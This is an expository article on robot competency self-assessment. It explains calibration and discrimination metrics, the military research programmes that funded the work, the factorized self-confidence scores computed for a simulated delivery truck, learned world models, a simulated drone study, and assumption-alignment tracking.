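# Machine self-confidence and competency self-assessment in autonomous robots

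## What a robot's assessment of its own competence is

Competency self-assessment is a robot's own estimate of how well it can do a given task in given conditions. For example, before a self-driving delivery truck leaves the depot, its software might report an 80% chance of arriving within half an hour, and a dispatcher would use that number to decide whether to send it. Robotics researchers have worked on such estimates since at least 2015, mostly to help the people who rely on a robot decide which jobs to give it. Some express the estimate as a score of the robot's trust in its own ability, which they call machine self-confidence.

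The 80% is invented for illustration, but *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar truck. It carries doughnuts along a road network where a motorcycle gang is waiting to steal them. Roadside sensors give some information about where the gang is. The truck can make a detour to locate the gang first, which takes longer, or drive straight to the address and risk an ambush. The dispatcher doesn't know in detail how the software chooses and can only let the run go ahead or call it off before it starts, so a good decision depends almost entirely on whether the reported number is reliable.

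Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2021), in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, call this proficiency self-assessment and define it as a robot's capacity to forecast, estimate or measure its own performance on a task, given a particular context and environment. The definition is broad enough to cover a bare probability, a set of measurements that tend to accompany good performance, and an explanation of why the robot can or can't do the task. Reports often combine these. In a user study, *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), participants read a robot's estimate that it would put a drinks can in a basket three times out of five, a warning that it might drop the can on the counter, and a report that it had succeeded at a similar task seven times out of ten.

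### Before, during and after

Norton and colleagues classify assessments by when the robot makes them. An *a priori* assessment comes before the task, an *in situ* assessment during it, and a *post hoc* assessment after it. The dispatcher can use the first to decide whether to send the truck, the second to reconsider after learning that a road is closed, and the third to judge whether the truck needs better hardware or software.

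An estimate made in advance can go out of date. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, simulated a robot that carried cargo to one of three destinations across ground with craters and dust. One version computed its confidence once, before leaving, and headed for the destination with the highest score. The other also recomputed its confidence whenever its observations differed enough from its predictions. Each version made 100 attempts per environment. The two did equally well when the map stayed correct, but when the researchers moved the obstacles shortly after departure, the version that reassessed made significantly more deliveries. Its internal simulator matched the true dynamics of the environment exactly, so only the obstacle positions could be wrong, an advantage that a robot outdoors would lack.

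### How attempts become a number

A few terms recur in all of this work. A *policy* is the rule or trained network that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. At each point on the road network, the truck's policy chooses whether to go straight, left, right, or back, or to stay put. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at the task under a policy, real or simulated. An *outcome* is any result of the rollout that someone cares about, such as delivery time, the number of encounters with the gang, or the number of damaged doughnuts. The *competency standard* is the level of performance that an evaluator sets for judging the outcome.

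Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, train a model of the world on recorded trajectories, run the robot's policy inside that model many times, and use the simulated trajectories to estimate the probabilities of outcomes the user has chosen. If 800 of 1,000 simulated runs bring the truck to the address within thirty minutes, the estimate is 80%. If the dispatcher instead wants the doughnuts there within twenty minutes, and only 300 of the same runs are that fast, the estimate falls to 30%. Nothing about the truck, the roads or the gang has changed, so a confidence figure is incomplete without the standard of success used to compute it.

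A low estimate is different from an uncertain one. Norton and colleagues point out that a robot can have high confidence that a sequence of actions will fail. Another robot, with a poor model of its task, may predict a wide range of possible results and have no way to tell the better ones from the worse.

### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers ask two separate things of a stated confidence: whether the number is right, and whether it puts attempts in the right order.

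*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of success. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the condition for a robot policy as

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c,

where C is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Among all the attempts on which the robot states 80%, it should succeed at 80%. Suppose it states 80% on ten tasks and succeeds at six. Its success rate is 60%, so there is a gap of 20 points, and the robot is overconfident.

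Ten tasks are very few, though. A perfectly calibrated robot with an 80% chance of success on each task would succeed at six or fewer out of ten about 12% of the time. Sixty successes out of a hundred would be much harder to attribute to bad luck.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) turns such gaps into one figure. The evaluator sorts attempts into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin without regard to its sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the attempts:

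ECE = Σ (attempts in bin ÷ all attempts) × |success rate in bin − mean confidence in bin|.

If the robot states 40% on another ten tasks and succeeds at five, that bin has a gap of 10 points. The ten tasks above have a gap of 20 points, and each bin holds half the tasks, so the ECE over all twenty is the average of the two gaps, or 15 points. Confidence usually changes during an attempt, so the evaluator also has to choose which moment's confidence to score. Zollo and Zemel mainly use the confidence before the first action, when a person can still cancel the attempt.

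A robot that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and states 70% confidence before every one has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a dispatcher decide which runs to cancel. Choosing which runs to cancel depends on *discrimination*, which is how well stated confidence ranks successes above failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, as in the formula in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026). For example, suppose two successes have stated confidences of 90% and 60%, and two failures have 70% and 30%. The success has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Chance is 50%, which is also the AUROC of the robot that always states 70%.

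A robot can be overconfident and still tend to report higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on judging their own performance and found their reports generally overconfident. Even so, every model's confidence separated correct judgments from incorrect ones better than chance, with AUROC between about 53% and 93%. Overconfidence of this kind is easier to correct than confidence that ranks attempts poorly. An engineer can collect some attempts with known results and fit a rising curve from stated confidence to observed success. This lowers inflated confidence but keeps the attempts in the same order, so it can't improve a poor ranking.

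The *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between confidence and result, is sensitive to both faults. A lower score is better. The robot that stated 80% and succeeded at six out of ten tasks scores 0.28. It would have scored 0.24 if it had stated 60%.

A confidence estimate can get a high AUROC just because it reflects how easy the task is, how well the attempt is going, or how close the episode is to its end. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained language-model agents, not robots, to state at each step how likely the whole episode was to succeed. After training on recorded episodes, their confidence reached an AUROC of 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85 in three text-based environments. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained confidence in two of the three. The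 trained confidence still had some predictive value after Hathidara removed the effects of step number and output length. Few robot evaluations use the cleaner test of comparing successes and failures at the same task and the same step, and without it a high AUROC may show only that the system can tell hard tasks from easy ones.

### Where the work came from

The idea of reporting a machine's self-confidence through its competency boundaries, the limits within which it can do its job, goes back to a 2015 conference paper by Hutchins, Cummings and colleagues. According to Israelsen and Ahmed's *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022), that scheme required human experts to assign confidence values in advance for every scenario the system might meet. This is hard to do once a robot operates outside a narrow set of situations, and much of the later work,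 including Israelsen and Ahmed's own factorized machine self-confidence, tries to have the robot compute the values itself.

Two American military programmes paid for much of that work. In 2018 the Office of Naval Research funded a project called SUCCESS, which the U.S. Department of Defense's *FY2018 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* (2018) lists under self-assessment of proficiency. Carnegie Mellon University led it, with Brigham Young, Tufts and the University of Massachusetts Lowell. The budget was $7.5 million over five years, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Autonomous systems need to predict, monitor, judge their own performance* (2018). Aaron Steinfeld, who headed the project, said at the time that robots were poorly equipped to predict how well they would do a task, to sense whether it was going well, or even to tell afterwards whether they had done it properly.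 The paper by Norton and colleagues, which distinguishes three times of assessment, has authors from all four universities.

The second programme was Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced in January 2019. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) asked for learning systems that continuously assess their own performance as conditions change and pass the result to human team-mates in a form they can easily understand. In its example, a passenger chooses between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it can distinguish people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99% accuracy but has done so fewer than 100 times. Neither percentage is the probability of arriving safely, and the passenger still has to decide how far to trust the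 higher one, given the shorter record behind it.

The solicitation, DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, divided the work into four parts:

- a memory of the conditions the system has met;
- a way of summarising its behaviour as strategies, for instance "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly";
- competency statements that people can understand;
- demonstrations on military platforms in a second phase.

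Contracts worth $20.9 million in total went to SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging and BAE Systems.

The fullest account of results comes from BAE Systems. The company said its first software release, in July 2020, provided a "baseline capability" to detect environments for which a system had no training, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) reported results from the programme's second year. The tests used a neural network that estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated car, on 80,000 generated images with conditions including rain, snow, dusk and night. A separate monitor identified more than 95% of the conditions that affected the network's competence. In 90% of trials, it predicted which strategy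 the network would use, where a strategy means a group of similar activation patterns inside the network. Its performance estimates had a fidelity score, based on the Brier score, of 99% when it could use the full set of conditions it had learned, and 80% when it was limited to a high-level summary. The drop matters because the programme wanted statements people could take in quickly. The figures are also the developer's own, for one network in one simulator, and they measure how well the monitor forecast the network, not whether anyone made better decisions with the forecasts.

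DARPA also funded the delivery simulations of Conlon and colleagues and a project at Charles River Analytics that recovered an agent's strategies from its observed behaviour alone. DARPA's *CAML* page now marks the programme as complete and lists no results, so it is unclear how the planned demonstrations on military platforms turned out.

### What the estimate is about

In an example from Norton and colleagues, a robot that has to fetch a bin of screws computes a low confidence and says, "I am unlikely to pick up the bin without dropping it." The person working with it asks why. The robot's statement could be about any of four things.

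- **The robot's body.** The gripper is worn and can't hold that much weight.
- **Its policy.** The network that moves the arm never trained on bins of this shape and usually fails with them.
- **Its current internal representations.** The robot's present estimate of where the rim of the bin lies is poor, and some further state inside the robot represents that estimate as unreliable.
- **A future event.** The bin will probably fall. Attempts in conditions like these have mostly ended that way, and the robot represents nothing about the cause.

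The word "self" in the field's name leaves open which parts of a robot are being assessed. Israelsen and colleagues, for instance, define the agent as algorithms, models and data, and treat the hardware as part of the context, along with the weather and the traffic. A worn gripper would therefore fall outside the "self" that their method assesses.

Knowing where in the robot a confidence number comes from does not help much in deciding what the number is. Zollo and Zemel study vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They compute confidence from the probabilities that the network assigns to its own next action, which are internal to the network, and then read the result as the probability that the task will succeed, which is a fact about the world. The engineering leaves open whether such a number represents the network's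 state or only carries information about it, as smoke carries information about fire.

Philosophers would describe the difference in terms of what an internal state represents. A higher-order representation is about another of the system's own representations, while a first-order representation is about anything else, such as a bin or a fall. Higher-order theories of consciousness hold, roughly, that a mental state is conscious only when the system represents itself as being in that state. On such a theory, a robot's forecast that it will drop a bin has no bearing on consciousness, however well calibrated it is, but a robot that represents its own visual estimate as unreliable has at least one relevant ingredient. ECE and AUROC do not measure this difference.

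## Self-confidence computed from the robot's planning model

The doughnut truck chooses its route using a model of the roads and the gang. Israelsen and colleagues use the same model to estimate how well the chosen route is likely to go. Their framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), splits the truck's confidence into five factors and gives formulas for two of them.

### The truck's planning problem

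The truck's software treats each delivery as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a standard description of a series of choices with partly random results. It has four parts:

- **States.** Each state is a pair of positions, one for the truck and one for the gang.
- **Actions.** These are the moves open to the truck at each step, such as turning left or staying put.
- **A transition model.** This gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier matters: how the truck got to an intersection has no effect on what happens next.
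- **Rewards.** Each step earns a number. The truck loses 100 for every step on the road, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 for reaching the address.

A truck that arrives after eight steps on the road therefore collects 1,000 − 800 = 200. The reward values are arbitrary, and a designer more worried about ambushes could raise the penalty for capture. This version of the problem also assumes that the roadside sensors always show where the gang is. With patchy sensors, the truck would have to plan over a set of possible gang positions. Israelsen and colleagues set aside this harder case for simplicity.

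A *solver* is an algorithm that takes the MDP and returns a policy. It looks for the policy with the highest value, where the value of a state s is the average total reward from there on:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. One solver, value iteration, repeatedly updates its estimates for every state until they settle. This finds the best policy but takes too long when there are very many states. Monte Carlo tree search covers only states the truck could reach from its current one, by simulating moves up to a fixed number of steps ahead, called the search depth. A shallow search is fast but may miss an ambush six moves away.

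### The five factors

The factors cover different places where a delivery could go wrong:

- **Alignment with user intent** is how well the MDP matches what the supervisor wants. It should fall if, say, the software derived its rewards from a spoken instruction that it may have misread.
- **Model validity** is how well the transition model matches what actually happens on the roads. A model that divides space and time more coarsely should score lower.
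- **Solver quality** is how good the policy is, given the model. It should rise when the tree search can afford more simulations.
- **Expected outcome** is how well the likely results meet the evaluator's standard. An order to pass through some distant place on the way should lower it.
- **Past experience** is the record on similar tasks, including those of other trucks. It should be low on a first delivery.

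Only solver quality and expected outcome have been worked out in detail. Israelsen and Ahmed studied these two by assuming that the other factors were ideal, as if the software understood the supervisor perfectly and the model described the task perfectly.

The other three factors are harder to compute because they concern how someone turned a real delivery into an MDP. Model validity is perhaps the closest to having a usable formula. The software could log its runs and test how probable they are under its transition model, but it has no logs before the first delivery in a new town. For alignment, existing methods check whether a reward function ranks actions as the user would, but Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for checking whether the MDP includes everything the user cares about. For past experience, there are only suggestions so far. How to merge the five factors into one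 number is also an open question. The software could report the lowest, or list all five instead.

### Scoring the expected outcome

The outcome score compares the rewards that the truck can expect with a standard that the evaluator sets. The calculation goes as follows.

1. Simulate many rollouts of the policy in the model, and record the total reward z of each one, without discounting.
2. Choose a standard z*, the lowest acceptable total. With the rewards above, z* = 0 means that the truck must arrive within ten steps without being caught.
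3. For each rollout above the standard, take the excess z − z*. Add these up and divide by the number of *all* rollouts. This is the upper partial moment, UPM.
4. For each rollout below the standard, take the shortfall z* − z, and average it over all rollouts in the same way. This is the lower partial moment, LPM.
5. Divide UPM by LPM. The ratio is 1 when expected excess and shortfall balance. It runs from 0 to infinity, which is awkward to report, so the last step maps it onto a scale from −1 to 1:

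score = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−log(UPM/LPM))) − 1 = (UPM − LPM) ÷ (UPM + LPM).

The two forms are equal because e^(−log(UPM/LPM)) is just LPM/UPM.

Suppose a task has two equally likely outcomes, 25 and −5, and the standard is 0. The UPM is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 and the LPM is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Their ratio is 5, and the score is (12.5 − 2.5) ÷ (12.5 + 2.5), or 2/3. The score is well above zero even though the chance of meeting the standard is only 50%, because the possible gain is five times the possible loss.

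The ratio comes from finance, where analysts use it to rate investments by their gains and losses relative to a target. According to Israelsen and Ahmed, Aitken and colleagues first applied it to robot self-confidence in 2016. Part of its appeal is that people also tend to judge risky prospects by gains and losses from a reference point, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in prospect theory.

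Israelsen and colleagues ran the best possible policy 10,000 times on one typical delivery. The total rewards formed two clusters, one for safe arrivals and one for captures. Captures were slightly more common, and the score was negative. Since no better policy existed, the low score reflected the difficulty of the delivery, not poor planning. They also compared three road layouts, with 1,000 rollouts each. In the first, the truck could not reach the address without being caught, and the score was −1. The second gave the truck some chance of escape but few ways through, and the score was still low. The third had several escape routes and several paths to the address, and it scored well above the other two.

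### Why not report the planner's own value?

The solver already computes V(s), the average reward it expects, but Israelsen and colleagues give several reasons not to report it as the robot's self-confidence. An evaluator would have to decide what value is acceptable in every state, including states that the truck will almost never visit. The scale of the rewards is also arbitrary, since multiplying them all by ten makes every value ten times larger but leaves the truck's behaviour unchanged. In practice, designers adjust rewards until the robot behaves well, so the totals may mean little to anyone else.

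A more basic problem is that V(s) is an average, so it can be the same for a safe route and a risky one. Ignoring discounting, the truck always arrives after eight steps on the slow route and collects 200. On the fast route, it has a 70% chance of arriving after two steps, for 800, and a 30% chance of being caught after two steps, for −1,200. The fast route therefore also averages 200 (560 − 360). A dispatcher would probably want to know which route the truck was about to take. With the standard at 0, the slow route scores 1 and the fast route scores 200 ÷ 920, or about 0.22.

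So the outcome score does carry information that the average leaves out. It is closer to the average than it first looks, though. UPM minus LPM is always equal to the average reward minus z*, so the score can be written as

score = (average z − z*) ÷ (average distance of z from z*).

The sign of the score depends only on whether the average reward is above or below the standard. The spread of outcomes affects only how far the score is from zero.

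The score can also rank policies differently from the planner. Israelsen and colleagues say that, ideally, a policy with a higher value should get a higher confidence score, but their ratio doesn't guarantee this. If the chance of arriving safely on the fast route rises to 90%, its average reward becomes 600, three times that of the slow route, and a solver that maximises average reward will choose it. But its score is about 0.71, still below the slow route's 1, so the truck would report less confidence in the plan it chose than in the one it rejected. That may suit a cautious dispatcher, but it means that the score and the planner reflect different preferences.

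### Different prospects with the same score

Very different outcome distributions can get the same score. If every rollout is above the standard, the score is 1, whether the margin is 1 point or 1,000. The score is 0 for an even chance of gaining or losing 5 points, and also for an even chance of gaining or losing 500.

The more worrying cases trade probability against size. These three prospects all have a ratio of 5 and a score of 2/3 when the standard is 0:

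| Chance of meeting the standard | If it does | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +25 | −5 |
| 99% | +1 | −19.8 |
| 1% | +495 | −1 |

A supervisor who reads a score of 2/3 as "about two chances in three" would be wrong in all of these cases. Because the score isn't a probability, an evaluator also can't compute its expected calibration error directly, and has to go back to the rollouts and calculate the share that met the standard.

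The *Omega ratio*, a variant of the score, ignores the size of gains and losses and divides the probability of meeting the standard by the probability of missing it. A delivery one minute late therefore counts the same as a truck lost to the gang. On the same −1 to 1 scale, the score becomes 2p − 1, where p is the probability of success, so the three prospects score 0, 0.98 and −0.98. Israelsen and colleagues recommend the Omega ratio when the outcome is simply success or failure, and the averages otherwise. They also suggest computing the score at several values of z* to get a fuller picture.

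### Outcomes in ranked classes

Often a supervisor cares about things that the reward function was never meant to express, such as how many doughnuts arrive undamaged. *Generalized outcome assessment* handles these by sorting rollouts into classes and ranking the classes from worst to best. The evaluator picks the lowest acceptable class as z*, and the ratio becomes

Σ over z ≥ z* of (z − z* + 1) P(z) ÷ Σ over z < z* of (z* − z) P(z),

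where P(z) is the share of rollouts in class z. The "+ 1" gives credit to a rollout that lands exactly on the standard, which would otherwise add nothing to the top of the fraction.

Suppose there are four classes, numbered 0 to 3, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and the standard is class 2. The ratio's numerator is 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.0, and its denominator is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4. The ratio is therefore 2.5, and the score is (1.0 − 0.4) ÷ (1.0 + 0.4), or about 0.43. The chance of meeting the standard is 0.4 + 0.3, or 70%.

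The classes make the score easier to relate to a supervisor's question, but the score now depends on how the evaluator defines them. If the evaluator merges classes 0 and 1 into one failure class, the denominator falls to 0.3 and the score rises to about 0.54, even though the rollouts are the same. The score also counts every step between classes equally, even if one step is a dented box and the next is a wrecked truck.

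### Solver quality

A low outcome score can result from a hard delivery or from bad planning by the truck. Israelsen and colleagues show this on the third road layout, the easy one, using a policy from a solver that had stopped before its estimates settled. Every rollout ended below zero, and the outcome score was −1. The score was correct for that policy, but a supervisor who saw only the score might conclude that the roads were impassable. The solver quality score is meant to distinguish the two causes, and Israelsen and colleagues say that both scores should be shown together.

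The ideal test would compare the truck's policy with the best possible one. If the best policy were available, however, the truck would simply use it. The framework instead compares the truck's everyday solver, the *candidate*, with a *trusted* solver that has more time and computing power than the truck can carry. It simulates rollouts under both policies and measures how far apart the two distributions of total reward are, using the squared Hellinger distance:

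H² = 1 − ∫ √(p(r) q(r)) dr,

where p and q are the two probability densities. H² is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. For two bell curves of equal width whose means lie two standard deviations apart, it is about 0.39.

This needs two adjustments. A distance has no direction, so the method adds a plus sign if the candidate has the higher average reward and a minus sign if it has the lower. It also has to allow for scale. If one solver reliably earns 1 point and the other reliably earns 2, their distributions don't overlap and H² is close to 1, but the difference is trivial when rewards on other tasks run from −1,000 to 1,000. The method therefore multiplies H by the square root of

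(difference between the two average rewards) ÷ (range of rewards seen in training).

A final curve maps the result onto a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means the candidate is as good as the trusted solver.

The adjustment for scale can change the score greatly. In one made-up comparison, the candidate had a somewhat lower average reward and a wider spread than the trusted solver. It scored 0.667 when the range of rewards was 5, 0.215 when the range was 0.5, and 0.002 when it was 0.05. The adjustment also hides some differences that the Hellinger distance was meant to detect. When two solvers have the same average reward, the multiplier is zero and the score is exactly 1, no matter how much their risks differ. A candidate that always took the slow route would count as equal to a trusted solver that always took the 70% gamble.

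#### Predicting the trusted solver

The framework predicts the trusted solver's results with a *surrogate model*, because running the solver on every new delivery would defeat the purpose. Before the truck goes into service, engineers run the trusted solver on many training tasks and record the rewards. They train the surrogate to predict the average and spread of those rewards from features of the task. On a new delivery, the truck simulates only its own policy and compares the rewards with the surrogate's prediction.

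For the truck, the surrogate was a pair of small neural networks. Israelsen and colleagues generated 500 random road networks and kept 341, dropping those that were too tangled or in which the truck started right next to the gang or the address. The surrogate's only inputs were the number of intersections and the probability that a move takes the truck where it was meant to go. Two road networks that differ only in where the gang starts would therefore get the same prediction. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that other features probably matter too, including how far the truck and the gang start from the address. The surrogate also summarises rewards as a bell curve, which they concede is sometimes a poor fit because the truck's rewards often form two clusters.

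#### Results for the truck

The first two tests compared solvers directly, without the surrogate. On a network of 13 intersections, the trusted solver searched nine steps ahead. Candidate solvers that searched six to ten steps ahead performed about as well, and those that searched only one to three steps performed much worse.

On a network of 45 intersections, the trusted solver searched 25 steps ahead, and only the candidates with depths of 22 and 28 performed nearly as well. The candidates with depths of 7 and 10, which had done as well as the trusted solver in the small town, did very badly. A useful self-assessment should catch this kind of change, because a dispatcher would see no difference in the software itself.

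More search wasn't always better, though. In the large network, a candidate that looked only one step ahead scored 0.83, higher than those that looked 4 to 19 steps ahead. According to the paper, a truck that looks moderately far ahead can detect the danger but can't find a way around it, so it hesitates and loses points for time, while a truck that barely looks ahead keeps going.

The later tests used the surrogate on the small network, with a trusted solver of depth 8. When the truck moved as intended only 25% of the time, a depth-3 candidate was slightly better than the trusted solver, and a depth-1 candidate was moderately worse. At 75%, the depth-3 candidate was slightly worse and the depth-1 candidate much worse. Planning ahead helps more when moves are reliable. The surrogate also predicted that the trusted solver's results would be volatile whenever moves were less than 90% reliable,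 and that below about 65% adjusting the search settings would help little.

None of this shows directly that the scores predict success. The best evidence that they do comes from the 341 training networks, where the researchers simulated one delivery per network. Successes were more common when both scores were high. The researchers made this comparison after fixing the formulas, so they had not tuned the scores to fit it. However, the result is only a general tendency in a simulator, with one attempt per network, and some deliveries with low scores on both factors succeeded by luck.

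### When the robot has to learn its model

The truck's designers wrote its transition model by hand. The physics of a robot arm or an aircraft is usually too complicated for that, so later work simulates the rollouts in a learned *world model*.

In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed trained a neural network to predict the next state from the current state, the action and a memory of earlier steps. They trained it on random actions so that it wouldn't be tied to one task. For each forecast, the network was given only the true starting state and predicted everything after that. They tested it on two standard simulated problems, balancing a pole on a cart and pushing a ball to a target with a two-jointed arm. They compared it with a network that predicted probabilities but had no memory, and with one that had memory but gave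 a single prediction instead of a range. The table shows Brier scores for forecasts of success, where lower is better.

| Problem | Memory and probabilities | Probabilities only | Memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| Cart, noisy actions | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Arm, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Arm, noisy actions | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Arm, hidden changes in strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

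Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. On the noisy cart, both simpler models scored worse than that, so a supervisor would have been better off ignoring them. The full model scored better than 0.25 everywhere. It can also forecast specific outcomes. For one starting position, it gave an 83% chance that the ball would reach the target within 15 seconds and a 4% chance that it would move faster than 0.8 metres per second.

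This model covers only *aleatoric* uncertainty, the randomness in the task itself. It leaves out *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from learning the model from limited data and shrinks with more data. Epistemic uncertainty is high when a robot is in unfamiliar conditions, and even small uncertainty about the model can compound over a long forecast and greatly change the predicted outcome. *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2023) accounts for epistemic uncertainty by replacing the model's fixed parameters with a probability distribution over them. On two simulated problems, the new model's estimates of outcome uncertainty were calibrated over the whole length of the task.

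### A simulated aircraft

The fullest application of generalized outcome assessment to a robot with a learned model is in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, February 2025). The robot was a simulated fixed-wing surveillance drone with a wingspan of 2.6 metres. It had 60 seconds to fly within 25 metres of as many of six targets as it could. It learned its world model from 40,000 one-minute flights with random control movements. Each second, it chose the actions that the model predicted would earn the most reward.

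The aircraft earned a reward of 10 for visiting a target and lost 0.01 for hitting the ground. These values may steer the planner well enough, but an operator shouldn't have to interpret them, because they understate the importance of a crash relative to a target. The researchers therefore scored three outcomes that an operator could understand: battery left at the end, time to the first target, and number of targets visited. They ran 25 rollouts in still air and 25 in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second.

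| Outcome | Still air, mean (standard deviation) | Wind, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

The confidence scores reflected these differences. For finishing with at least 40% of the battery, the system would report "very good" confidence in still air and "very bad" in wind. For visiting at least three targets, it would report "very good" in still air and an even chance in wind. For reaching the first target within 20 seconds, it would report "very good" in both conditions. In wind, the aircraft sometimes reached that target sooner than in still air, perhaps because the wind carried it, and sometimes only in the last few seconds of the 20.

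A light aircraft predictably does better without wind, as Conlon and colleagues acknowledge. Their contribution is to show that the score responds to the spread of outcomes as well as the average. The study doesn't establish that the forecasts would hold for a real flight, because no real aircraft flew and the rollouts took place in Gazebo, the same simulator that produced the training flights. Twenty-five rollouts is also a small sample for the strongest statements, because even if all 25 succeed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 11%.

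The verbal labels have the same problem as the scores they are based on. "Very good" covers any score above 0.5, and the battery outcome used a separate class for each percentage point. Suppose the standard is to finish with 10% of the battery left, and 90% of rollouts finish with 9% while the rest finish with 50%. The score is 0.64, so the operator would read "very good" even though nine flights in ten would miss the standard. The flights in the study didn't have this distribution of outcomes, but the formula allows it.

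Slow simulation is another obstacle. Simulating the rollouts for a 60-second mission took about 47 seconds on a laptop, while computing the scores from them took less than a millisecond. A ground robot can stop while it computes a new estimate, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air.

### When the model is wrong

All of these scores come from simulated attempts, so they can be no better than the model used to simulate them. Israelsen and colleagues describe a case in which high fuel prices lead the gang to stop chasing vehicles and wait at spots that are hard to escape from. If the truck's model still has the gang roaming the roads, the truck might simulate 10,000 deliveries and succeed in 95% of them when the real chance of success is 40%. With that many rollouts, the sampling error is less than half a percentage point. More rollouts would shrink it further but would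 not correct the 55-point error caused by the outdated model.

Israelsen and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at something to overrate themselves because they lack the knowledge to see their mistakes. The framework's model-validity factor partly addresses this problem, since a low score would warn the supervisor not to rely on the other two. But it is one of the factors without a worked-out formula, and the most natural way to compute it requires records of past runs. The framework also assumes that the robot's perception is accurate. If the truck misjudges where the gang is, it will start every simulation from the wrong place.

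A robot can catch some errors by reassessing its confidence during the trip. The cargo robot that Conlon and colleagues simulated did this, but only its map was wrong. Reassessing helps less against the ambush. The truck may detect nothing unexpected until the gang appears, and if it then simulates the rest of the trip with the same faulty rules for the gang's behaviour, the new score will also be wrong.

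Learning a distribution over models, as Acharya and colleagues do, should widen the forecast where training data are sparse. This helps most when the robot's inputs look unfamiliar, and less when a road with a hidden ambush looks like any other. The remaining option is to compare the robot's predictions with real attempts, for instance with a Brier score, but this reveals overconfidence only after some deliveries have failed. Israelsen and colleagues accept that their method has such blind spots and present it as a complement to assumption-alignment tracking, which checks a robot's design assumptions one by one instead of simulating their combined result.

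## Checking design assumptions and learning where the robot fails

Other methods compare the robot's current situation with its designers' assumptions, or with situations in which it has failed before, rather than simulating outcomes.

### Assumption-alignment tracking

Gautam, Whiting and colleagues (2022) introduced assumption-alignment tracking (AAT) in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*. A robot using AAT monitors whether the assumptions behind its software hold, and predicts its performance from the result. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) presented a fuller version in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* and tested it on two simulated robots and a real robot arm.

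One of the simulated robots has to reach its charger before a deadline, driving around walls and other robots. An overhead camera captures the whole scene. A mapper turns the image into a map, a planner finds a path, and a controller drives the wheels. The mapper assumes that the robot is blue, the charger is red and nothing else has either colour. The planner assumes that obstacles stay where they are, and the controller assumes that the robot goes straight when it drives forward.

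The prediction works as follows.

1. Designers write a small program, an *alignment checker*, for each assumption they can test. One measures noise in the camera image, for instance. They also write a few *progress checkers*, which for this robot track its average speed and the share of the distance it has covered.
2. The software smooths the alignment results, since a single odd reading can cause a false alarm. Each new value is 0.3 times the previous value plus 0.7 times the latest reading.
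3. The planner estimates the remaining time as if every assumption held. For this robot, the estimate is four seconds of turning for each straight stretch of the path, plus 1.2 times the driving time at full speed.
4. The software searches its records of earlier runs for the moments when the checker results were most similar to the current ones. For each such moment, it looks up how long the rest of that run really took, divided by the planner's estimate at the time. This ratio is called η.
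5. Each similar moment gives a predicted finishing time, which is the time so far plus η times the planner's current estimate. Closer matches get more weight. The probability of success is the total weight of the moments whose predicted time meets the deadline.

Suppose the deadline is 150 seconds and 40 have passed. The path ahead has five straight stretches, which would take 50 seconds at full speed, so the planner's estimate for the rest of the trip is 4 × 5 + 1.2 × 50 = 80 seconds. The camera has become noisy, and the three most similar past moments have η values of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.8, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying the 80 seconds by each η and adding the 40 already passed gives finishing times of 128, 144 and 184 seconds. The first two meet the deadline, so the estimated chance of success is the sum of their weights, 80%.

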